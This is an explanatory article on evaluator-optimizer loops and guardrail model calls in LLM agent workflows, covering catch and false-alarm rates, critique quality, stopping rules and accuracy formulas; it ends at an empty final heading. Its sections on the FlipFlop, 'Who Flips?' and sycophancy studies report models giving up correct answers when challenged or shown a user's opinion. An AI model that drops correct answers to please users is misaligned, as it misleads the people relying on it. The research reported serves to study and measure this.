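# Evaluator-optimizer loops and guardrail calls in LLM agent workflows, and when a separate model call improves reliability

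## The two patterns and the terms they need

In an evaluator-optimizer loop, one call to a large language model writes a draft, another call judges it, and the draft goes back for revision until the judge accepts it or the program reaches a limit. A guardrail is a separate model call that checks a message, an answer or a proposed action and either allows or blocks it. In both patterns, the checking call costs money, takes time and makes mistakes of its own, so whether it makes the system more reliable depends on the task, how good the check is, and what information it has.

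### Calls, context and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model call is one request to an LLM and its response. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer manual for its Claude models, describes calls as stateless by default. The model keeps nothing from the previous request, so the calling program must send the whole conversation each time to continue it. The calling program can also include earlier replies that the model never wrote.

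This matters for checking because the second call can go to the same model, with different instructions and a different selection of text. That call has access only to the parts of the first call that the developer copies into it.

A model's context window is the text it can use during a call, including the response it is writing. Current Claude models have context windows of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect developers call context rot. A call at the end of a long conversation may therefore do worse than the same call with a short, clean prompt.

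Besides length, variation between runs may make a single call go wrong. Developers can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, but answers to the same prompt can still vary at temperature zero. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), includes a small test in which each prompt went ten times to two Claude models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned exactly the same text 98.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. Both models now have successors, and a differently worded answer isn't necessarily worse.

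Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether the results were right by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of general-assistant work (165 tasks) and one of simulated customer service (26 tasks). They score a model's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its runs that succeed. The score is 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 for one that succeeds in four runs out of five. All the models had low consistency, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Many models also did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Each run involved many calls, so the scores describe whole runs and not single calls.

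An average success rate doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. A model that gets 80% of tasks right might fail the same fifth on every run or a different fifth each time. Retrying may help if the failures vary, but if they don't, a new attempt will probably repeat them, and the model will need information it lacked before.

Most of the vocabulary for systems that combine several calls comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. It distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, models and tools follow paths that a programmer has fixed in code. For example, a program might always classify a support ticket, draft a reply and send it. In an agent, the model chooses the next step and the tool to use, such as a search or a database query, then looks at the result and chooses again. Given a support ticket,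 it might decide whether to look up the order, issue a refund or ask the customer a question.

Commenting on *Building effective agents* in December 2024, the software developer Simon Willison welcomed its distinction between workflows and agents, complaining that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone shares their definition. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) uses the word more loosely, describing the evaluator-optimizer loop as two "agents" where the 2024 guide described two calls. By the 2024 definition, the loop is a workflow because code determines which call comes next, though the generator inside it may well be an agent.

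### The loop and the guardrail

In the evaluator-optimizer workflow, as Anthropic defined it in 2024, one model call (the generator) writes a response and another (the evaluator) judges it and gives feedback, in a loop. Two research methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, already had models revise their work in response to written feedback.

In the companion code, Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a generator function sends the task to the model and gets a draft. An evaluator function then sends the task, the draft and criteria to the model, and gets back a verdict and feedback. If the verdict is PASS, the program returns the draft. Otherwise, it calls the generator again with the task, all the earlier attempts and the latest feedback.

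The demonstration task is to program a stack (a list that adds and removes items at one end) that can also report its smallest item, with every operation taking constant time. The first draft does this. The evaluator rates the core algorithm "correct and efficient" but still returns NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT because the draft lacks error handling, type hints and documentation. The generator adds all three, along with a rule that the stack accepts only whole numbers. The original task doesn't include this rule. The generator added it in response to the evaluator's feedback that the draft didn't handle invalid input.

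Anthropic has used several other names for the loop and its close relatives. *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) refers to the checking call as a "verification subagent", and *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls the whole pattern "generator-verifier". In May 2026 Anthropic began offering the loop as a product feature called "outcomes", announced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The developer writes a rubric (a list of criteria), and a "grader" applies it.

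Anthropic's 2024 guide covers guardrails more briefly, as an example of "sectioning", which means splitting a job into independent parts and running them at the same time. One instance of the model answers the user's query while another screens the query for inappropriate content. Anthropic says this tends to work better than having one call do both, but gives no figures. Developers also use guardrails to check an answer before the user sees it and an agent's action before it runs.

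A loop is meant to improve the output, whereas a guardrail only controls whether it passes. In an example from Anthropic's April 2026 post, a support system drafts email replies to customers, and one draft attributes a feature to the wrong pricing tier. In a loop, the evaluator points out the mistake and the generator rewrites the email. A guardrail would hold the email back, and the customer would have no reply until a person or another program wrote one.

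A guardrail therefore only has to give the right verdict, while an evaluator also has to describe the fault in a way the generator can act on. The generator then has to fix the fault without damaging the rest of the draft. But a guardrail can handle cases that a loop can't, such as a harmful request or an agent about to delete a database, where there may be no draft worth improving and the goal is to stop. A loop can also end as a guardrail if the program refuses to release a draft that still fails after the last round. The sample code in Anthropic's January 2026 post does this, stopping with an error after three failed attempts.

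Two related patterns from the 2024 guide also use extra calls to get better results. Prompt chaining splits a task into a fixed sequence of calls, each working on the previous call's output, and ordinary code can check the intermediate results. Voting runs the same task several times and combines the answers, for instance by flagging code when enough of the reviewing prompts find a vulnerability.

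### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Any check that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways, and it takes two numbers to describe it. Suppose a generator writes 100 drafts, of which 40 are bad, and a check sorts them like this (the figures are invented):

| | Bad drafts | Good drafts | All drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check rejects | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Check accepts | 10 | 54 | 64 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

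The catch rate is the share of bad items the check rejects, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of good items it rejects, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. Statisticians call the false alarm rate the false-positive rate, and the catch rate is one minus the false-negative rate.

Used as a guardrail, this check lets 64 drafts through, 54 of them good. The share of good drafts among those that reach the user rises from 60% to about 84%, but the number of good drafts falls from 60 to 54, because a guardrail can block good drafts but can't add any. Used in a loop, the same check sends 36 drafts back to the generator. Revision may repair some of the 30 bad ones and spoil some of the 6 good ones, but the table doesn't show how many.

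A useless check can score well on a single measure. One that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, while one that accepts everything never raises a false alarm and would be right on 60% of these 100 drafts. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to see whether the output is good will "rubber-stamp" it, which means its catch rate is close to zero.

The share of rejections that are mistakes also depends on how many of the items are bad. If the same check runs on 1,000 drafts of which only 20 are bad, it will reject 15 bad drafts and 98 good ones, so most of its rejections will be mistakes. This is a bigger problem for a guardrail on ordinary user traffic, where most requests are harmless, than for a loop around a generator that often fails.

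Measuring either rate also requires someone to decide, independently of the check, which items are bad. That decision can depend on the standard used. The first draft of the stack program met the task as the user stated it, so by that standard the rejection was a false alarm. But the evaluator's instructions also covered style and allowed a PASS only if there were "no further suggestions for improvements", so by those instructions the rejection was correct. An evaluator with that instruction will probably reject many drafts that the user would have been happy with.

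### When Anthropic recommends a second call

In 2024 Anthropic recommended the evaluator-optimizer loop for tasks with clear evaluation criteria where repeated refinement measurably improves the result. It gave two signs that a task fits: the model's responses get demonstrably better when a human gives feedback, and the model can provide such feedback itself. Its examples are literary translation, where a first version may miss nuances that an evaluator would spot, and complex searches, where the evaluator decides whether another round of searching is worthwhile.

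A team can test these signs separately, and probably should. To test whether feedback helps, a person writes comments on a few dozen drafts, the generator revises them, and someone who doesn't know which version is which compares the two. If the revisions are no better, no evaluator will make the loop work. If they are better, the model can write comments on the same drafts, and the team can measure how much of the improvement remains. The shorter wording in Anthropic's companion code requires only that responses improve "when feedback is provided" and doesn't mention a human. A team that reads only that version might try the loop with the model's own feedback, see no gain, and not know whether the generator or the evaluator was at fault.

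The advice of 2026 is more cautious about adding calls. In a March post, Anthropic advised developers to try a task as a single agent call first and keep it if the result is good enough. It recommended adding an evaluator-optimizer loop only when developers can measure the improvement over that baseline, and using a deterministic tool instead where one exists. A deterministic check is a test run by ordinary software, such as a compiler, a test suite or a linter (a program that checks source code for style and common errors). The post also advises against loops when users need an immediate response, when the task is simple and routine, such as basic classification, and when the criteria are too subjective for a model to apply consistently. *Building Effective AI Agents*, the Anthropic white paper behind the post, also advises against them when the evaluator lacks the expertise to give meaningful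 feedback.

In its April post, Anthropic again advises teams to start with the simplest pattern that could work. It says teams most often fail by building the loop without defining what the verifier should check. The pattern also relies on judging being a separate skill from producing, so the verifier may miss problems when judging the work is as hard as creating it. In January, Anthropic had already noted that more capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, could increasingly evaluate their subagents' work without a separate verification step. That model is now being phased out, so the case for a separate check may have weakened further for some tasks.

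These claims still need testing, because the guides contain no controlled comparison of a loop with a single call. They carry some weight, since Anthropic says it has worked with dozens of teams, and advice to make fewer calls runs against the immediate interest of a company that bills by the token. But the guides' figures are hard to interpret. The January post puts the token use of multi-agent systems at 3 to 10 times that of a single agent, while the white paper puts it at roughly 10 to 15 times. The advice is also not entirely consistent. Two months after warning against loops with subjective criteria, Anthropic was promoting outcomes for subjective qualities such as whether copy matches a brand's voice. It reported gains in task success of up to 10 points over "a standard prompting loop" without describing the tasks.

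The baseline that Anthropic recommends, a single call, is also too easy to beat. A loop that revises a draft once makes four calls: draft, verdict, revision and second verdict. For a similar price, a developer could run four independent attempts at the task and pick one by a vote or a test, and the loop may do worse than that even if it beats a single call.

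## How the loop runs, from draft to stop

An evaluator-optimizer loop takes about a dozen lines of code. This simplified version keeps a record of every draft and stops after a fixed number of verdicts:

```
draft   = generate(task)
history = []

for round in 1 .. max_rounds:
    verdict, scores, feedback = evaluate(task, criteria, draft)
    history.append(draft, scores, feedback)
    if verdict == PASS:
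        return draft
    if round < max_rounds:
        draft = generate(task, history)

return best_scoring(history), marked "did not pass"
```

On the first call the generator receives only the task. On later calls it also receives its earlier drafts and the evaluator's comments on them. The evaluator receives the task, the criteria and the current draft, and can return a pass or fail, a score for each criterion, and a written critique. The program needs only the pass or fail to decide whether to stop, but it needs the scores to compare drafts. The generator needs the critique, because a score of 2 out of 5 for accuracy doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

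The sample code that Anthropic published in 2024 is simpler, but it would be risky to run unchanged because it has no limit on rounds. Its evaluator can answer PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL, but the program treats anything except the exact word PASS as a rejection. If the evaluator never approves a draft, the loop keeps running and adding charges until someone stops it. Because the generator gets only the latest feedback, it may also undo a change it made in response to earlier feedback. The printed demonstration doesn't reach a PASS, because it ends with the second draft, before the evaluator has judged it.

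This example adds some invented details to the support email from the previous section. A customer on the Standard plan asks whether it includes scheduled exports and whether she can get last month's charge refunded. The evaluator has the company's price list and three criteria: statements about plans match the price list, the email answers every question, and it stays under 150 words.

In the first draft, the generator tells her that Standard includes scheduled exports and that her refund is on its way. The evaluator passes the draft on completeness and length but fails it on accuracy: "The first sentence puts scheduled exports in Standard. The price list has them only in Premium. Correct the tier and tell her she would need to upgrade." The generator makes both changes but writes so much about upgrading that it drops the refund. The evaluator fails the second draft on completeness because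 it doesn't answer the refund question. The generator still has its first draft, so it puts the refund sentence back, and the evaluator returns PASS on the third draft. The two rounds of revision bring the total to six calls.

With a limit of two verdicts, the program would have ended with two failed drafts, each meeting two of the three criteria. The first makes a false statement about what the customer has paid for, which is probably worse than the second, which leaves a question unanswered. Because the drafts tie on the number of criteria met, a program that returns the best draft also needs a rule for which failures matter most.

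### From Self-Refine to Outcomes

In Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a single model drafts, criticises and revises. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on how much computation to spend on each question, describes a separate feedback call that criticises the draft and judges whether it is correct. If the feedback call judges the draft incorrect, a revising call receives all the earlier drafts and feedback. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, report that Self-Refine improved results by about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, in two to four rounds. In the *ATLAS* experiments, though, the feedback call accepted the first draft on most questions, so the loop usually ended without a revision.

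In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, an agent writes down feedback on one attempt and keeps it in memory for the next. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that Reflexion used the known correct answer to decide when to stop. A loop with that information stops once the answer is right, so revision can't make a right answer wrong. Most deployed loops don't have the correct answer, so the evaluator has to judge which answers need revising, and it will reject some that are right.

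Anthropic's outcomes feature is a current commercial version of the loop. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer sends a description of the deliverable, a rubric and, optionally, a limit on iterations, which is 3 by default and 20 at most. The agent saves its work as files. A grader then scores the work on each criterion and sends the agent an explanation. The grader uses a separate context window, which is meant to keep the agent's choices from influencing it.

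Each evaluation ends with one of five results. "Satisfied" ends the loop, and "needs_revision" starts another iteration. "Failed" means the rubric doesn't fit the deliverable, for instance because it contradicts the description. The other two cover interruptions and reaching the limit. At the limit, the agent gets one more turn to acknowledge the result, and no further evaluation runs. The manual doesn't describe a way to restore an earlier version, so a developer who wants that option would probably have to save a copy after each verdict.

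*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), an Anthropic tutorial, shows a complete run. The writer agent had to produce a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, covering seven topics, with a word-for-word quotation from every source. After each draft, a new grader with the same model and tools as the writer opened every link and searched the page for the quotation. The first draft failed on two topics. It discussed demand charges (fees for peak power use) without a figure, and it took the net loss of EVgo, a charging company, from a news site when the rubric required a company filing. The writer added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and found a document on the US securities regulator's website. The grader rejected the document because it was a press release that EVgo had filed, and the rubric required a quarterly or annual report. The writer then found the annual report,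 and the third verdict was "satisfied". The run took 12 minutes and 56 seconds.

The accepted brief still breaks the rubric's rule that each quotation must support the claim it accompanies. The quotation for EVgo's loss is the heading of an income statement, which gives the dates but no loss figure. The grader passed it anyway, perhaps because the linked page contains the number.

Anthropic also reported that using outcomes improved task success by 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint files in its internal benchmarks. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the starting success rates or the extra cost. It's also unclear whether the 8.4% is in percentage points or a relative increase. From a starting rate of 50%, it could mean a rise to 58.4% or to 54.2%. Anthropic adds that one customer, Wisedocs, now reviews documents 50% faster, but this doesn't show a gain in accuracy.

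### What makes feedback usable

The writer could act on the feedback about the charging brief because it identified the failing topic, the unsuitable document and the kind of document to use instead. An evaluator can miss the fault, or notice that something is wrong without locating it.

Tyen and colleagues tested finding mistakes and fixing them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistaken step in each, if there was one. Human annotators without special expertise marked the solutions for four of the five kinds and agreed almost perfectly. Five models then had to name the first mistaken step or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. When the models had to reason about every step separately, they more often reported mistakes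 in solutions that had none.

For the second test, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake, and it rewrote that step and continued from there. Depending on the puzzle, 18% to 44% of the wrong answers became right, while 0% to 11% of the right answers became wrong. (A solution can reach the right answer despite a mistaken step.) Rewriting from a randomly chosen step fixed only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and in most cases turned more of the right ones wrong. So PaLM 2 could often fix a mistake when given its location. The test included only 45 right answers for most puzzles, so the figures for right answers that became wrong are rough. Today's models are also much better at finding mistakes than the models of 2023. But a team whose loop isn't helping can still use the method as a diagnostic, by writing the location of each fault into the feedback by hand and checking whether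 the revisions improve.

A model can improve a text just by revising it, so a better second draft doesn't prove that the feedback was good. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain comes from the second pass itself. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revise the same first drafts, which scored 72.33 on a writing benchmark, and changed only the feedback.

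| Feedback given to the generator | Gain in score |
| --- | --- |
| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| A critique by an untrained evaluator 15 times larger | +1.49 |
| A critique by an evaluator trained for this generator | +2.78 |

About two thirds of the improvement with the large untrained evaluator could therefore have been achieved without any critique. A team that compares its loop only with the first draft would credit the evaluator with the whole improvement.

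The trained evaluator in the last row learned from the revisions its critiques led to. For each draft it wrote four critiques, and the generator revised the draft once under each. A judge model then read the task, draft, critique and revision, and scored whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, and whether that weakness improved. Training favoured critiques that scored above their group's average. In a separate comparison of untrained models, a judge rated larger evaluators' critiques more highly, but the resulting revisions were hardly better on average. A larger generator working from the same critique improved its draft much more. If this holds for bigger models, a developer who can afford only one stronger model should probably use it to revise.

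WebLoop, the system in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains a single model to write, criticise and revise web pages, and tests every page in a real browser. Its evaluator sees the requirements and the page's code but not the test results. For the first 15 training updates, the evaluator's reward was the share of failed requirements it correctly marked as failed, minus the share of met requirements it wrongly marked as failed. After that, the main reward was how much better the page worked, on average, after three revisions based on the critique.

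For a model of 9 billion parameters, learning to criticise seems to have helped mainly by improving its first drafts. The full loop scored 41.5 on one benchmark of working web pages and 38.9 on another, while a version that learned only to write and revise scored 40.0 and 26.7. Most of the gap on the second benchmark was already there in the first drafts, which scored 34.2 with the full training and 22.6 without training in criticism. Revision then added 4.7 points with the full training and 4.1 without it. On the first benchmark, revision added less with critiques (2.4 points) than without them (4.4), perhaps because the better first drafts left less to fix.

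In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied what a critique should contain. Their model takes one criterion at a time and produces a score, a reason for the score, a suggestion specific enough to act on (such as "insert a step before the final conclusion to apply the non-negativity constraint"), and a rewritten answer. In a test with a small model, 73.5% of the rewrites were better than the original. The figure fell to 60.5% without the reason and 61.6% without the suggestion. Training on the rewrites alone gave 62.4%, so adding only the reason or only the suggestion didn't help. This suggests that feedback should cover both what is wrong and what to change, as in the email example. But GPT-5 both wrote the training examples and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from imitating GPT-5's preferences.

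### What revision does to a right answer

In the main CriticGen result, 73.2% of answers improved, 20.1% stayed the same and 6.7% got worse. In the same test with Mistral-7B, an older small model, 27.4% got worse. These figures probably understate the damage, because the judge assessed only the criterion the rewrite was meant to satisfy. By that measure, the revised support email would count as an improvement even though it dropped the refund.

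The repair rate is the share of rejected bad drafts that revision makes good, and the break rate is the share of rejected good drafts that it makes bad. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence on break rates with its FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and then a simulated user challenged every answer, right or wrong, in one of five ways. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17%.

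The challenges contained no information about the question, so the experiment shows how a generator responds when its answer is rejected without a reason. Models changed 24.8% of their right answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 54.4% when told "I don't think so, are you sure?" Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but accuracy still fell because most of the original answers were right. GPT-4, for example, started at 88.4% accuracy and changed 10.4% of its right answers, a loss of about 9 points. It also changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, which could add back at most 3.5 points. A loop does less harm because the evaluator accepts many of the right answers, so the generator doesn't reconsider them.

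In real loops, a mistaken rejection usually comes with an argument. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with seven models answering multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each time a model was right, the researchers showed it a coherent argument for a wrong option, without claiming that a user disagreed. The break rate under this confident, mistaken critique, meaning the share of right answers the model gave up, was 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B, 23.4% for GPT-5.1 and 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The length of the argument made little difference on average. In a comparison across models, the model being challenged explained 77% of the variation, and the model that wrote the argument explained 12%. The models' reasoning modes were turned off, so the same models may hold up better in normal use.

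In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven recent commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. A model may change its answer simply because someone asks again, so they compared every challenge with a matching conversation without it, a control the FlipFlop experiment lacked. On 240 moral judgements, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the matching conversation when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, and Claude Opus 5 showed no increase. Across ten of the models, the ranking for stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking for disputes. On arithmetic, where there is a correct answer, one model recalculated and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without showing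 any work.

In a loop, a bare rejection resembles the disputes, and a critique that includes the evaluator's preferred answer resembles the opinions. A general score for how easily a model gives in therefore won't predict its behavior in a particular loop. A better test is to send the generator false rejections, in the loop's own format, on drafts known to be good. Nowicki and Bhat advise strictness, arguing that a grader that is too strict only adds an extra loop. If the break rate is high, though, such a grader can also lead the generator to spoil a good draft.

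### When to stop, and which draft to return

Every loop needs a maximum number of rounds, because no other rule guarantees that it will end. The most common rule for ending it sooner is to stop when the evaluator accepts the draft. This can fail because the evaluator accepts too readily or too rarely. In the *ATLAS* experiments, the evaluator usually accepted the first draft. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), the evaluator's approval never ended a loop early on any of 60 test questions. *ATLAS* also describes a stricter evaluator, which must reject every draft until the generator has made at least two revisions. This prevents early acceptance, but it also forces two revisions on drafts that were right from the start.

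Extra rounds also give a bad draft more chances to pass. With the 75% catch rate from the invented example in the previous section, a bad draft has a 25% chance of passing on each verdict. If revision never fixes it and the evaluator's errors are independent, the chance that it passes within three verdicts is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. A score threshold has the same weakness if the scores are noisy, since a mediocre draft will eventually score above the threshold by chance. But the developer can raise or lower the threshold without rewriting the evaluator's prompt.

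Another approach is to stop when revisions no longer change much. *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and improves proposals for telescope time, stops when two successive drafts have a text similarity above 0.90 and the score has changed by less than one point, or after three rounds. It requires both high similarity and a stable score because chance variation could produce either one alone. The approach suits repeated revision because changes tend to shrink over time. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that they were large at first, then shrank roughly exponentially to a low level. But a text can stop changing much without being good. One question in Shrivastava's study was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The correct answer is no, but the generator's answer grew from 16 words to 162 in four rounds.

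*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) treats the decision to stop as a trade-off between quality and cost. Each draft has a score *x* between 0 and 1, and each further round has a cost *c*. If the cost is in the same units as the score, another round is worthwhile while the expected improvement is greater than *c*. The improvement can't exceed 1 − *x*, so at a score of 0.95 and a cost of 0.05, another round isn't worthwhile. A team using this rule needs a reliable score and must measure past runs to estimate how much a typical revision adds.

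A deterministic check, where one exists, avoids most of these problems because it always gives the same result for the same draft. In *WinSyn* (2026), a system that generates test questions about business data, a model writes the critique against a rubric, and ordinary software determines whether the result is valid. The loop ends when the software accepts the result or the program reaches its limit. The software can check only what its rules cover, so a schema validator would accept the support email's wrong tier as long as it was in the right field.

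Some systems let the generator decide when it has finished. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a model proposes changes to make a program run faster, and it tended to stop too early, either after one large gain or after several failures in a row. To counter this, the researchers prompted it to continue and restarted the process from scratch several times.

Shrivastava compared several stopping rules on the same drafts. For each of the 60 questions, Llama 3.1 8B wrote an answer and revised it until there were six versions, and each rule then picked the version at which it would have stopped. The same small model served as generator, evaluator and judge of quality. Always running six rounds gave an average quality score of 0.670, and the table compares the other rules with that score.

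| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always stop after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the evaluator approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Stop when the meaning stops changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| As above, or when a judge's score stops rising | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the best-scoring round afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

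The rule that consulted a judge after every round stopped early but still used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because the judging used so many. Of the rules that a live system could use, returning the first draft did best, though its lead of 0.030 could be chance (p = 0.17). The questions had short answers that one draft could often get right, so the result may not apply to long reports or code.

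Loops can also stall or oscillate. In a stall, the generator can't make the requested change, and the same complaint returns every round. Nowicki and Bhat warn developers to watch for runs that always reach the limit with the same kind of issue, because the extra iterations cost money and don't converge. A simple safeguard is to stop when the same criterion fails twice for the same reason, and then start afresh or ask a person. Oscillation can happen when two criteria conflict. The evaluator marks the support email as too long, the generator shortens it, and the evaluator then marks it as incomplete. An evaluator that sees only the current draft can't detect that it is reversing its own request. Self-Refine gives the generator all the earlier feedback, which may help because the generator can then try to address both complaints at once. There is little evidence on how often oscillation happens.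 *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* reports no persistent oscillation, but it mainly tracked how much the text changed, not whether an evaluator kept changing its requests.

The last row of the table supports returning the best draft instead of the last one. If revision sometimes makes a draft worse, the best version will often be an earlier one, and on these questions it came after 2.7 rounds on average. But the gain of 0.115 is an upper limit, because the same noisy judge picked the best version and then scored it. Suppose all six versions were equally good and the judge's scores varied randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.09. Picking the highest of the six scores would still show a gain of about 0.11.

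A deterministic score doesn't have this problem. If a program keeps the draft that passes the most tests, that draft passes at least as many as the last one. When the judge is a model, a team can test whether keeping the best draft helps by having one judge choose the draft and a different judge, or a person, score it.

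## When a check raises accuracy, and when more attempts do better

Revision repairs some drafts and spoils others, so its net effect depends partly on how many drafts were already good. A first estimate of that effect uses the accuracy of the first draft (*p*), the evaluator's catch rate (*c*) and false alarm rate (*f*), and the generator's repair rate (*r*) and break rate (*b*).

### One revision

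In the simplest loop, the evaluator judges the first draft, the generator revises it after a rejection, and the program returns the revision without another verdict. A good draft turns bad only if the evaluator rejects it and the revision then spoils it, which has probability *fb*. A bad draft turns good only if the evaluator catches it and the revision repairs it, which has probability *cr*. The accuracy of what the program returns is therefore

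*p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

The loop raises accuracy only if the repairs, (1 − *p*)*cr*, exceed the losses, *pfb*. The two are equal when *p* = *cr* / (*cr* + *fb*). If the generator's accuracy is already above this value, the loop lowers it.

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* = 0.7, *r* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, which puts break-even at 0.921. The table shows what happens to 1,000 first drafts from a weaker generator and 1,000 from a stronger one.

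| | 60% accurate | 95% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good drafts the evaluator rejects | 60 | 95 |
| Good drafts the revision spoils | 18 | 28.5 |
| Bad drafts the evaluator rejects | 280 | 35 |
| Bad drafts the revision repairs | 140 | 17.5 |
| Accuracy afterwards | 0.722 | 0.939 |

The stronger generator loses accuracy because it writes 19 good drafts for every bad one, so most rejections are mistakes. Accuracy would still fall, to 0.9465, even if the evaluator caught every bad draft. Halving the false alarm rate would raise accuracy to 0.953. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same formula and points out that at 95% accuracy, no repair rate can make up for spoiling more than one good draft in 19.

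A loop can raise accuracy even when its evaluator rejects good and bad drafts equally often. Break-even is then *r* / (*r* + *b*), or 0.625 with these rates, so a generator that starts at 60% would improve slightly from having random drafts revised. An improvement over the first draft therefore doesn't show that the evaluator can tell good drafts from bad ones.

### Judging every revision, or starting again

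The loop in the previous section judges every draft, including revisions. To work out its accuracy when there is no limit on rounds, let *G* be the chance that a draft that is good now leads to a good accepted answer, and *B* the same chance for a draft that is bad now. Then

*G* = (1 − *f*) + *f*[(1 − *b*)*G* + *bB*]

*B* = *c*[*rG* + (1 − *r*)*B*]

The evaluator accepts a good draft immediately with probability 1 − *f*. Otherwise the generator revises it, and the loop continues with a draft that may be good or bad. A bad draft can lead to a good answer only if the evaluator rejects it first. If *G* is the probability of ending with a good answer when the first draft is good, and *B* is the probability when it is bad, the final accuracy is *pG* + (1 − *p*)*B*. With the same illustrative rates, *G* is 0.985 and *B* is 0.530. The weaker generator now reaches 0.803 and the stronger one 0.962,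 and the break-even accuracy rises to 0.972.

So the same evaluator and generator that did harm at 95% accuracy now help, because the evaluator catches most of the drafts that revision spoiled. Of the 130 drafts that the evaluator rejected at 95% accuracy, 95 were good before revision and 84 were good after it, so a program that could not call the evaluator again would have done better to return the originals.

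The program could also throw away a rejected draft and send the original prompt again. If it resamples like this until the evaluator accepts, its accuracy is the share of accepted drafts that are good:

*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

This gives 0.818 for the weaker generator and 0.983 for the stronger one, both better than the loop. At 60% accuracy, both methods need just over one and a half drafts on average. Resampling does better here because a fresh draft is good 60% of the time, compared with 54% for a revision of a rejected draft. If first-draft accuracy fell below about 53%, revision would do better.

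The other common baseline is majority voting, also called self-consistency. The program returns the most frequent of several answers and needs no evaluator. With three independent attempts at 60% accuracy, the chance that at least two are right is 64.8%. Voting usually does better, because wrong answers often differ and split their votes. Voting works when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice options, but a program can't count votes among three differently worded emails.

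### The ceiling on resampling

More attempts can't raise accuracy above the share of accepted drafts that are good. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how much this limit matters for code. For HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, they used the original tests as the evaluator and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, so several of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

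They also assigned a reward of 1 to each correct program, a penalty to each wrong program that passed, and no reward if nothing passed. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

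With few attempts, the evaluator may reject every draft. The program then returns nothing, which counts as a failure. To account for this, Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the resampling formula must be multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of attempts and *s* is the share of drafts that the evaluator accepts. At 60% first-draft accuracy and the illustrative rates, success is 0.54 with one attempt, 0.724 with two and 0.807 with four. With a single attempt, the check works like a guardrail and can only lower the number of right answers.

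Iyengar found that an agent with one attempt per issue resolved 32.5% of the real software issues in SWE-Bench Verified, and that filtering its patches through a model that judged them lowered this to 25.1%. The best settings were no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more. A guardrail may still be worth using despite this loss if a bad patch does more harm than no patch.

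### Rates from real experiments

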